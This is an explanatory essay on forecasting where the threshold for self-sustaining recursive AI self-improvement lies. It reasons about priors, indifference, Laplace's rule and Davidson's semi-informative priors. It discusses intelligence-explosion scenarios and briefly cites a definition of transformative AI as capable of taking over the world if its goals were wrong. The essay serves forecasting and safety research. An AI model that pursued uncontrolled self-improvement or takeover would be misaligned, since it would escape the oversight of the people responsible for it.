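# Forecasting the threshold for recursive self-improvement when its location is unknown

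## What is the threshold for recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. Many authors hold that this process changes at some level of capability, called the threshold. Below the threshold, AI makes research somewhat faster, but progress keeps its pace only as long as people add researchers and computing power (compute). Above it, AI contributes enough to keep progress speeding up without these additions. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies, and it may be close to present systems or far beyond them.

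AI already helps to improve AI in small ways. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists AI systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of new AI systems. The essay counts all of these as recursive self-improvement, whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains escalate or fizzle out. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to get better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more of a kind it already has would not. He adds that a true case should escape diminishing returns. The broader definition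 is better for forecasting because forecasters want to find out whether returns will diminish, and the stricter definition rules that out in advance.

### The loop as a chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the loop to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which strike other atoms and split them. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. In the analogy, improvements to AI take the place of neutrons. One improvement makes the AI a slightly better researcher, the better AI finds k further improvements of about the same size, and each of those leads to k more.

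A single initial improvement then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … improvements. If k is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is two improvements for k = 0.5 and ten for k = 0.9. The loop then multiplies human effort by a fixed factor, which may be large. If k is above 1, each round produces more improvements than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

An optimising compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster, and applying it to its own code creates a self-improvement loop that dies out. Yampolskiy supposes that the first application might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, with later gains approaching zero. On those illustrative figures, the second gain is about a seventh of the first, so k is roughly 0.15.

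In AI research, k presumably changes as systems become more capable. A more capable system should find more improvements, which raises k, but the easy improvements are found first, leaving harder ones, which lowers it. Economists model these opposing effects with a growth equation. The threshold is the capability level at which k passes 1, and there may be no such level. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computation and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. His other two scenarios are a "combustion", with k barely above 1 and economic growth rising gradually as AI takes over more of the work, and an "explosion", with k well above 1.

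Growth need not be fast once the threshold is crossed. When Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago first sustained a chain reaction, on 2 December 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The level rose so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the promptly released neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth past the threshold therefore depends on both how far k exceeds 1 and how long one round of the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. For AI, the generation time ranges from seconds for redesigning the auxiliary software around a model, to months for improving the pretraining process (the long first stage of training), to decades for developing a new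 kind of chip-making machinery.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. The reactor example illustrates what a threshold in a feedback loop is, but it is not evidence that AI research has one.

### Three events under one name

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often conflate three events that could happen years apart: AI begins to help with AI research, the resulting acceleration becomes self-sustaining, and capability grows without limit in finite time.

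AI already helps with AI research, but this is a fairly weak claim. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies feed back into their own development in some way, and that AI has long done so.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a state in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The test would be to hold the number of researchers and the stock of chips constant and see whether the percentage growth of AI capability falls, stays level or rises. A level rate, which is ordinary exponential growth, marks the border between fizzling out and accelerating. Nobody has run this test. Staff and compute at the leading developers have both multiplied year after year, so fast progress alone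 does not show that the loop sustains itself. From the data they could find, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is growing stronger, though they call the calculation very rough.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for growth without limit in finite time, a mathematical idealisation in which the curve of capability approaches a vertical line at some date. Most authors use the phrase more loosely, for any very rapid rise in capability that may follow once the loop sustains itself, and this report does the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability can outgrow every exponential curve and still never reach infinity at any date. To reach it, the rounds of the loop would have to shrink quickly towards zero duration. The essay's author doubts that anyone in the field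 expects a literal infinity, since capability would hit some ceiling first.

From here on, "the threshold" means the lowest level of AI capability at which self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. It is the middle of the three events, and reaching it doesn't guarantee any particular level of capability afterwards. The acceleration might even be temporary. If AI improves only one component of the training process, the gains can run out. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, after which the acceleration ends unless AI starts to improve other components.

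People also confuse the threshold with the full automation of AI research. Full automation could arrive without self-sustaining acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, or if experiments have to wait for scarce compute. The threshold could also be crossed while people still do part of the work, because the definition holds the number of human researchers fixed and does not require it to be zero.

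### Von Neumann's critical size and Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a threshold goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured in 1949 on automata that build other automata. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann proposed "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that each machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", and every automaton produces more complex and more capable successors. He gave no figure for the critical size. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement and said it was hard to tell how close the field was to "this threshold".

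The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

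Yudkowsky judges the condition "sufficient, but far more than necessary". It seems sufficient because human researchers can already improve AI, and a machine that surpasses everyone at everything would surpass them at that too. It is more than necessary because the argument relies on only one of the activities in the definition. A machine could be excellent at computer science but poor at charming or manipulating people, and still improve itself recursively. Even within computer science, "far surpass" is a stronger requirement than the argument needs, since a less capable system might compensate for the lower quality of its attempts by making more of them.

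The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if returns diminish or the loop runs into a bottleneck. The inference rests on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers had already named the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation of machines. If the thesis is false, a machine could be more intelligent than every human and each of its successors could still be a smaller improvement than the last. Good's condition is therefore sufficient if any level of capability is. But it is a poor place for a forecaster to put the threshold, because the actual threshold may be far below a system that outdoes humanity in every respect.

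### What a date would require

A statement such as "AI will cross the threshold in 2030" combines three unknowns: where the threshold lies, where AI stands now, and how fast AI is moving. Invented numbers make the difference between them plain. Suppose that an index of capability puts today's best system at 100 and that the best score rises by 10 points a year. If the threshold is at 105, AI reaches it in six months. If it is at 130 the wait is three years, and if it is at 200 the wait is ten. A forecaster who knows the present position and the speed exactly still has no way to choose among these dates. (The speed may also change on the way, since AI that contributes more to research should move the index faster even before the loop sustains itself.)

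Test scores over several years show how capable AI systems are and how quickly they have improved, but extending the trend does not reveal where the threshold lies. Fermi's nuclear pile illustrates the problem. Each time his team drew the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then leveled off, until the last withdrawal, after which it kept rising. Anyone who had only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi expected the change because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium, and he had calculated in advance that the pile ought to become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody has a comparable understanding of cognitive algorithms, and he does not expect such precise predictions for AI.

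Measuring how much each gain in AI capability adds to research would help forecasters extrapolate when the feedback loop will sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this arguably the most important empirical exercise on the subject, but they report almost no evidence on one of the quantities it needs, the response of research effort to AI capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the method also faces a difficulty in principle, because feedback measured over a short range of capability is only limited evidence about higher ranges, and when the loop is close to the threshold, small measurement errors reverse the conclusion about whether it will sustain itself.

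### Ranges on a simplified scale

Calling the threshold a "level" is a simplification because it assumes a single scale of capability. Skill and quantity of search can substitute for each other, so a system that tests a million mediocre ideas may get as far as one that tests a hundred good ones. The threshold is therefore a boundary across many combinations of skill and search, and a system might cross it at any of several places. The skills that matter for AI research may also be more advanced than other skills, which would make an index that averages them together imprecise. In practice, forecasters track a proxy for the ability to improve AI, such as a benchmark index.

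Even the numbers on a scale are partly a matter of choice. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A single scale is still good enough to reason with, as long as we don't read much into the distance between two points on it.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a forecaster has to spread probabilities over a scale of possible locations. The probabilities a forecaster assigns before considering a piece of evidence are called the prior. The forecaster then updates them on that evidence, and the updated probabilities become the prior for the next piece.

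A credible interval is a range that, given what the forecaster knows, contains the true value with a stated probability. On the invented index, a 90% credible interval from 105 to 180 means the forecaster believes there is a 90% chance that the threshold lies between those two scores. The interval's width reflects how much the forecaster knows, so someone with better information could have a narrower interval for the same threshold.

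Forecasters can bound the threshold from below and above. A lower bound is a capability level that the threshold is known or believed to exceed, usually that of systems people have already built and run without any takeoff. An upper bound is a level that the threshold is unlikely to exceed. The common choice is an AI that matches human researchers at computer science, because people with that skill are the ones who improve AI now. Both bounds are capability levels, not dates. The upper bound also applies only if a threshold exists, so a forecaster who takes the fizzle seriously has to reserve some probability for there being no threshold.

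## Why does ignorance widen the forecast instead of moving the threshold further away?

Forecasters don't know enough to single out the level of capability at which the threshold lies. This isn't evidence that the threshold is far away, because they would be just as ignorant if it were close. People often infer that it is far away, but that is a claim about AI research and needs evidence about AI research, for example a reason to think that better AI will add little to the pace of research until systems are far more capable than they are now.

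Forecasters who find that they know less than they thought should spread their probability more widely, moving some of it from the levels they favoured to levels both nearer to present systems and further away.

### From "nobody can tell" to "not for a long time"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) calls this kind of inference the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which someone concludes that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued on the blog Marginal Revolution (the "MR" of the title) that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander adds that people had for years reasoned the same way about the arrival of advanced AI.

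Some people infer that the threshold must be far away from the fact that no trend leads to it. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a trend in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works. He wanted a measure that improves regularly enough to extrapolate and has a particular score that robustly implies human-level AI, but he knew of none. Computer chess had once offered both a regular trend and a clear endpoint. Programs had improved steadily for two decades, the endpoint was beating the world champion, and forecasters who extended the trend predicted almost exactly the right year, 1997. Without that endpoint, the same trend would have given no date, early or late.

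A forecast based on a good trend can still be too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a computer would need about a hundred teraflops (a hundred trillion operations per second) to equal the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years before he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky concludes that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". Without a usable trend, the date could therefore be earlier or later than expected.

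Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that not seeing how to do something feels much the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before it. He was replying to people who infer that AGI must be decades away because researchers can't see how to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one in Chicago. Yudkowsky picked these cases with hindsight, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was correct.

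If he is right, the feeling is weak evidence. An observation changes a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the threshold is near, and thinks that researchers would report seeing no path 90% of the time if it were near and always if it were far. Hearing them say so lowers the 20% to about 18%. The evidence is stronger when it comes from people inside the leading projects than from outsiders, whose failure to see a path mostly reflects their own position. Fermi, for example, could see how to make his pile work three months before it ran.

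Experts have trouble predicting when the event will happen. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. This is a good reason to give any one expert's date little weight, but it doesn't support people who argue that everyone else may therefore ignore the event. A forecaster who sets the dates aside still has the distribution they had before hearing them, and that distribution gives some probability to the next few years.

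Ord (2026) writes in *Broad timelines* that officials tend to respond to this kind of uncertainty by picking the credible date that suits them or by waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He compares the first group to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because experts consider that outcome credible too. As for waiting, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses remain.

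None of this means the threshold is near. Alexander says only that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, the answer "sometimes" turns out to be soon. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is equally sceptical of people who claim to know that smarter-than-human AI is imminent and those who claim to know that it is incalculably far off.

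### A worked example

Suppose AI is at 0 on some scale of capability, and two forecasters both give the threshold a median of 50. Each describes their uncertainty with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle. The more confident forecaster chooses a standard deviation of 10, and the other chooses 30.

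The wider curve puts almost 5% of its probability below 0, which is impossible if AI at 0 has not crossed the threshold. The less confident forecaster therefore discards that part and scales up the rest, which nudges the median from 50 to about 52. The two forecasts then look like this:

| Where the threshold lies | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.003% | 4.6% |
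| 10 to 40 | 15.9% | 29.2% |
| 40 to 60 | 68.3% | 27.4% |
| 60 to 90 | 15.9% | 29.2% |
| Above 90 | 0.003% | 9.6% |

The median has hardly moved, but the chance that the threshold lies within the next ten points rises more than a thousandfold, from about 3 in 100,000 to 4.6%. If AI gains ten points a year, those are the chances that the confident and less confident forecasters, respectively, give to crossing the threshold within a year. Someone who heard only their medians would miss this disagreement.

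The far end grows as well, to 9.6%. It grows more than the near end only because it has no upper limit. The band from 90 to 100 gets the same 4.6% as the band from 0 to 10, and everything beyond 100 gets the other 5%. The probability added at both ends comes from the middle, where the confident forecaster had put more than two thirds of the total. A forecaster who was sure that the threshold lay in the next ten points would also have to change their forecast. If they admit to knowing no more than the forecaster with the wide curve, their probability for that band has to fall from near certainty to 4.6%.

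The confident forecaster's figure of 1 in 32,000 also depends on the exact shape of the curve, including how thin its tail is four standard deviations from the middle, and nobody has evidence about that shape. A logistic curve with the same median and standard deviation looks almost identical when plotted, but it gives a chance of about 6 in 10,000 for the next ten points, nearly twenty times as much as the normal curve.

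The median of 50 in the example was arbitrary. A forecaster with no idea where the threshold lies can't justify a median any more than a narrow curve. The example therefore shows what happens when a forecaster widens a distribution they already have, but not where that distribution should come from.

### What "I don't know" commits a forecaster to

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2013 essay that he didn't know which decade an intelligence explosion would come in, and that his readers didn't either. He added in parentheses that even this kind of "I don't know" has to correspond to some probability distribution over decades, only not a tight one. In an early version of the essay, he gave his own median as about 2035 and that of Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher, as about 2080. He kept only the 45-year gap in the published version, explaining that he had come to think of attempts at timing as a distraction.

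Both men had very broad credible intervals, so their distributions must have overlapped a great deal. Yudkowsky still thought the difference between the two "I don't knows" was too large to ignore, and he was trying to find its cause. Looking for a cause makes sense only if a median reflects some belief about the world. If both distributions had expressed pure ignorance, and pure ignorance had a unique shape, they would have matched.

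A broad distribution also rules out some forecasts. In May 2013, Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that human-level AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. Anyone who accepts both limits must leave more than 30% of the probability for dates after 2043 and more than 30% for dates before 2113. He remarks that he is admitting his inability to predict, yet still constraining his probabilities quite a lot. Someone whose median is 2035, for example, needs a distribution wide enough to leave more than 30% of the probability after 2043.

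Ord's forecast shows that such a distribution can guide a decision. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% credible interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He imagines a policymaker summing up a curve like this as "no idea when it will happen" and says this undersells it. He had wondered whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

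Ord bases his wide forecast on disagreement among experts. He argues that to make a narrow forecast, a forecaster must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the question more clearly. The argument from ignorance also supports a wide forecast, but new evidence could weaken Ord's argument more easily, since experts might come to agree, for good or bad reasons, while the mechanism remains as poorly understood as before.

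### Equal chances on which scale?

The natural way to turn ignorance into a probability distribution is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The principle works well for a die, which has six faces, but capability is continuous, so a forecaster first has to decide what counts as one possibility.

Suppose the threshold lies between 1 and 100 on a scale of AI capability, and AI has already passed 10 without reaching it. If all the remaining values are equally likely, the chance that the threshold is below 20 is 10/90, or 11%. If each doubling of capability is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance is log 2 / log 10, or 30%. The median estimate of the threshold is 55 in the first calculation and about 32 in the second. Both calculations start from the same facts and treat the possibilities as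 equally likely, but the second gives nearly three times the chance that the threshold is just ahead.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found the same problem in geometry in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle.

- Choose two random points on the circumference and join them, and the chance is 1/3. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circumference between the other two corners.
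- Choose a random distance from the centre, and the chance is 1/2, because the chord is long enough whenever it passes within half a radius of the centre.
- Choose a random midpoint inside the circle, and the chance is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in an inner circle that has half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

Each method of choosing a random chord treats all chords alike, but in a different sense. Drory (2015) writes in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that Bertrand's paradox casts doubt on whether the principle of indifference applies, since it can yield contradictory results.

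Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, finds that there are exactly two ways to resolve the contradiction. The first is to say that Bertrand's wording covers several different questions, each with its own answer. The philosopher Louis Marinoff tried this, and Shackel argues that his attempt fails. The second way is to show that the original question was precise.

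The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a prior can represent ignorance if it respects every symmetry in what the forecaster knows. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pointed out that Bertrand does not specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so enlarging, shifting or turning the circle should not change the correct answer. Jaynes derived a single distribution from these requirements, with the answer 1/2, and reported that an experiment had confirmed it. Drory replies that one can express the same symmetries mathematically in different ways, depending on the procedure for selecting a chord, and that Jaynes's method can then reproduce every answer that indifference gives. He also describes a simple experiment that supports a different answer. Drory thinks the method is useful once someone has specified the procedure, but that it cannot determine which procedure to use.

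A forecaster of the threshold is worse off than Jaynes was. There is only one threshold, so no experiment can show how often thresholds fall in each band. Symmetry doesn't settle the choice of scale either, because the right symmetry depends on what the numbers on the scale mean. If only ratios are meaningful, each doubling should get the same probability. If only differences are meaningful, each ten-point interval should. Even in chess, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over Elo ratings does not spread it evenly over the odds of winning.

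### How much does the arbitrariness matter?

A critic can point to a wider spread than 11% to 30%. If a forecaster gives equal chances to equal steps in the square of the score, the chance that the threshold lies below 20 falls to 3%. Equal steps in the reciprocal give 56%. The result also depends on the ends of the range. If the threshold could be as high as 1,000, the chance falls from 11% to 1% when all values are equally likely, and from 30% to 15% when equal ratios are equally likely. A critic might say that a method with results anywhere from 1% to 56% only restates the forecaster's assumptions.

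Much of this criticism is right. No prior is neutral, and a forecaster who presents 11% or 30% as what ignorance implies is claiming too much. But the criticism doesn't support the claim that the threshold is far away. To make the chance of a near threshold negligible, a forecaster has to choose a scale that concentrates probability at high values, or put either the upper end of the range or a narrow peak far above present systems. Each of these choices is a claim about AI research that the forecaster would have to defend.

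Giving 50% to every statement about the threshold doesn't avoid the problem. Alexander suggests this figure for any statement about which one is totally uncertain, such as the made-up claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic". But a forecaster who gives 50% to a threshold below 20 and 50% to a threshold below 40 has left no probability for a threshold between 20 and 40, which makes no sense when its location is unknown. Alexander similarly objects to people who list a hundred possible outcomes and give each of them 1%, because nothing guarantees that the outcomes are equally specific or equally likely.

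The choice of scale can at least be argued from evidence, because it reflects a belief about how gains in capability feed back into research, and growth models and measurements bear on that belief. A forecaster who treats each doubling alike expects the next doubling of capability to matter about as much to the research loop as the last one did, while one who treats each ten points alike expects the same of ten-point steps. Evidence about the upper end, such as the level at which AI would match human researchers, affects the forecast even more, as the sensitivity to a range of 1,000 shows.

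Yudkowsky proposed that a forecaster in this situation start with a space of models broad enough to contain something like the truth, give more prior weight to simple and regular ones, update on history, and then change parts of the model to see how far the answer moves. He also warned against forecasts that are too wide. Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades. If a method still gives wide intervals in all directions after updating on that history, it either started from priors that were too uninformative or updated too little on the data.

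Yudkowsky places the threshold somewhere between a better optimising compiler and a very fast artificial von Neumann, and says that his distribution over that range comes mostly from prior ignorance. He reasons that because the range seems wide, the parts close to its ends should be relatively narrow and so take little of the probability. This is fair on any one scale, but the choice of scale determines how much of the range is close to an end. For example, the stretch from 10 to 20 covers a ninth of the range from 10 to 100 on a linear scale, but almost a third of it on a logarithmic scale.

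A wide forecast does count against any theory that requires the threshold to be in one particular place. Yudkowsky notes that if a quantity could lie anywhere on a wide logarithmic scale, it is unlikely to fall within a factor of three of a given value. On a scale from one to a million, with all ratios equally likely, the chance is about 16%. On a scale from 1 to 100 it is nearly half, so the argument is strong only when the uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude. In that case, the argument weakens the prediction that the next model will cross the threshold as much as the prediction that the crossing will come exactly at human level.

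### Should a forecaster give a range of probabilities instead?

Some philosophers and statisticians would say the mistake is to demand a single distribution. They prefer imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of distributions. An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows the appeal. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A forecaster with a single probability gives a 50% chance of drawing red from either urn, which doesn't show that they know the mix in the first urn but not in the second.

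The distribution behind the number can represent part of that difference, because it determines how much the forecast changes with new evidence. Suppose the forecaster thinks every mixture in the unknown urn is equally likely, draws a red ball and puts it back. Their probability of red on the next draw rises from 50% to about 67%, while for the known urn it stays at 50%. Similarly, a forecaster with a wide curve for the threshold should change their mind faster on good evidence than one with a narrow curve.

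Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that assuming equally likely mixtures is another use of indifference and has the same problems. This is a good reply, and it suggests giving the chance of a near threshold as a range, such as "11% to 30%, depending on the scale". The range is more honest than either figure alone, and it still rules out a negligible chance.

The approach fails if the forecaster includes every possible distribution. One puts all its probability above 90, and no amount of safe progress or alarming acceleration below 90 would rule it out. Another puts all its probability on the next point. The forecast therefore runs from 0% to 100% and never narrows. To learn anything, the forecaster has to exclude some distributions in advance, which requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior.

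### The Knightian objection

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. In the LessWrong post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo (2023) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for the flaws and gaps in a person's model that the model itself can't account for. He contrasts the norm of reporting what one's model implies with the norm of adjusting that report for what the model might be missing. He thinks adjusting is reasonable for subjects like the long-run future, where it is hard even to know the right question.

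Ngo gives three ways a question can be the wrong one. It may be ambiguous, as when someone a century ago asks whether humans will be extinct in a thousand years and the future contains only digital people. It may rest on a confusion, such as asking how heavy phlogiston is, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Or the true answer may be one nobody can yet conceive. Someone in the 1820s who asked whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have considered computer science as an alternative. Ngo therefore suggests that a forecast give some percentage to true, some to false, and the rest to Knightian uncertainty.

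There may be no threshold, or none that a single index can capture. The idea of a loop that becomes self-sustaining may even turn out to be as misguided as the theory of phlogiston. A bell curve on a capability scale gives these possibilities no probability, which is a serious objection to such a forecast.

But the forecast depends on what the forecaster does with the remainder. Suppose someone puts 70% on the model with the wide bell curve and reserves 30% for the possibility that the model is badly wrong. The model gives a 4.6% chance of a threshold in the next ten points, which contributes 3.2% to the total. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the total could be anywhere from 3.2% to 33.2%. Ngo says that in practice people, himself included, often add the remainder to "false", where "true" is the side they think has the burden of proof. He calls this habit unprincipled. Here it would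 lower the forecast from the model's 4.6% to 3.2%, so admitting more ignorance would move the threshold further away.

In Ngo's own example, someone who can't imagine a plausible future where humanity and aliens cooperate might still report a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of it, to allow for everything they haven't thought of. By the same norm, a researcher who sees no way for the threshold to be close should still give that possibility a chance well above zero, and so should one who sees no way for it to be far. Applied to both cases, Knightian norms widen a forecast much as an ordinary wide prior does.

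In a discussion of AI catastrophe beneath Ngo's post, a reader makes a related point. If a forecaster's model is wrong, they fall back on their prior, so doubts about the model are reassuring only if the prior is. Another reader asks people who invoke Knightian uncertainty to say why this subject in particular defies prediction. Pinball defies prediction because small errors grow with each bounce until they swamp the forecast. The closest explanation for the threshold comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which notes that the feedback is hard to measure when it is close to the critical value. Forecasters should therefore expect large errors near the threshold, but this doesn't give them a reason to expect the threshold to come late.

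Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, whom Ngo quotes in the discussion, accepts most of the advice that comes with Knightian uncertainty. He agrees that people should expect surprises, widen their error bars and admit that their probabilities are imprecise, but he thinks they can do all this with ordinary probabilities. He is partly right about the threshold. A forecaster can assign probabilities to there being no threshold and to the threshold depending on a mixture of skills, but can't write down a possibility that nobody has thought of.

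Ngo suggests judging the size of that last part by the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long its author has thought about the subject and how many of its predictions have come true. By this standard it should be large, since nobody has yet made a confirmed prediction of the point at which AI research starts to sustain its own acceleration.

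## What can be learned from the fact that it has not happened yet?

As far as anyone can tell, no AI system has set off self-sustaining acceleration, so the threshold lies above every level of capability reached so far. Forecasters can therefore exclude those levels from their distributions. It is less clear how much a long run of failures should lower the probability that the threshold lies just ahead.

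### Optimisers that did not take off

An optimising compiler run on its own code is the simplest example of recursive self-improvement failing. The compiler gets faster, but it still applies the same list of optimisations, so it finds almost nothing new on the next pass.

Natural selection got much further, producing human intelligence through mutation, recombination and selection, with no foresight or model of the world. An enormous search compensated for this lack of skill. Yudkowsky cites a naive estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans appeared.

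Genetic algorithms are programs that imitate evolution, and some are hundreds of times more efficient than the most basic versions. They have designed radio antennas, an achievement Yudkowsky compares to evolving a single enzyme. In 2013 he thought genetic algorithms had far too little computing power to design anything like a spider's brain.

Compared with natural selection, human researchers have much more skill but have tried far fewer designs. Engineers often beat natural selection at particular tasks in a tiny fraction of the time (a car outruns a cheetah), but about seventy years of work on AI have not produced an intelligence explosion either.

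These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither natural selection nor human research is a closed loop. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but did not use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations. Human researchers get better tools from their discoveries, but they can't redesign their own brains. An AI could use each improvement in its next search. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an AI might take off while it is still much less skilled than a human computer scientist, provided it searches far more efficiently than natural selection did.

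### The frontier argument

Each of these optimisers combines a level of skill with an amount of search, and the best combinations so far form a frontier. A new system crosses the frontier if no earlier optimiser had at least as much of both. Developers cross the frontier all the time. The threshold lies somewhere beyond it, so a system can cross the frontier without reaching the threshold.

Yudkowsky says he lacks strong information that would let him stop worrying about any particular crossing. But many crossings have happened without an explosion, so he gives the next crossing much less than a 50% chance of starting one. He thinks it much more likely that some crossing will start one in the coming decades. He mentions Laplace's rule of succession as a way to justify this, but doesn't calculate any figures.

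The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule for questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen before. Suppose that every crossing has the same unknown probability p of starting an explosion, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. For a given p, the chance of n crossings without an explosion is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). For n + m crossings, the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more crossings pass without an explosion after n already have, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one explosion in the next m crossings is therefore m/(n + m + 1), and for the next crossing alone it is 1/(n + 2).

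After 20 crossings without an explosion, the next one has a 1 in 22 chance of starting one, or 4.5%. The chance that at least one of the next 20 does is 20/41, or 49%. It can therefore be reasonable to expect no explosion from any particular new system, but not to rule one out across the next 20.

The figure of 20 is arbitrary because there is no agreed way to count crossings. If a finer count gives 200, the chance that the next crossing is the threshold falls to 0.5%, but the chance that the threshold lies within the next 200 stays close to 50%. A forecaster who wants a date needs to know how long the number of crossings will take to double. At a constant rate, doubling would take as long as the field has existed. If crossings come faster as developers add compute and researchers, it could take only a few years.

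### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) develops this kind of reasoning for a different event, the arrival of AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year, this person learns how much labour and compute the field has used, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what they should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

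Davidson starts with Laplace's rule and treats each calendar year as a trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to the end of 2036. He rejects these figures because the same rule gives a 50% chance that the field would succeed in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. The 91% figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

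He fixes this by choosing the chance of success on the first trial instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. If that chance is 1/N, then under his preferred assumption about how fast to learn from failure, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule.

Davidson chooses N by looking at comparable projects. For example, he lists 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He settles on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all his arguments for this range fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

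The central value gives 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by the end of 2036. The result is higher when a trial is a fixed percentage increase in research inputs:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A percentage increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A percentage increase in compute for the largest systems | 2% | 15% | 22% |

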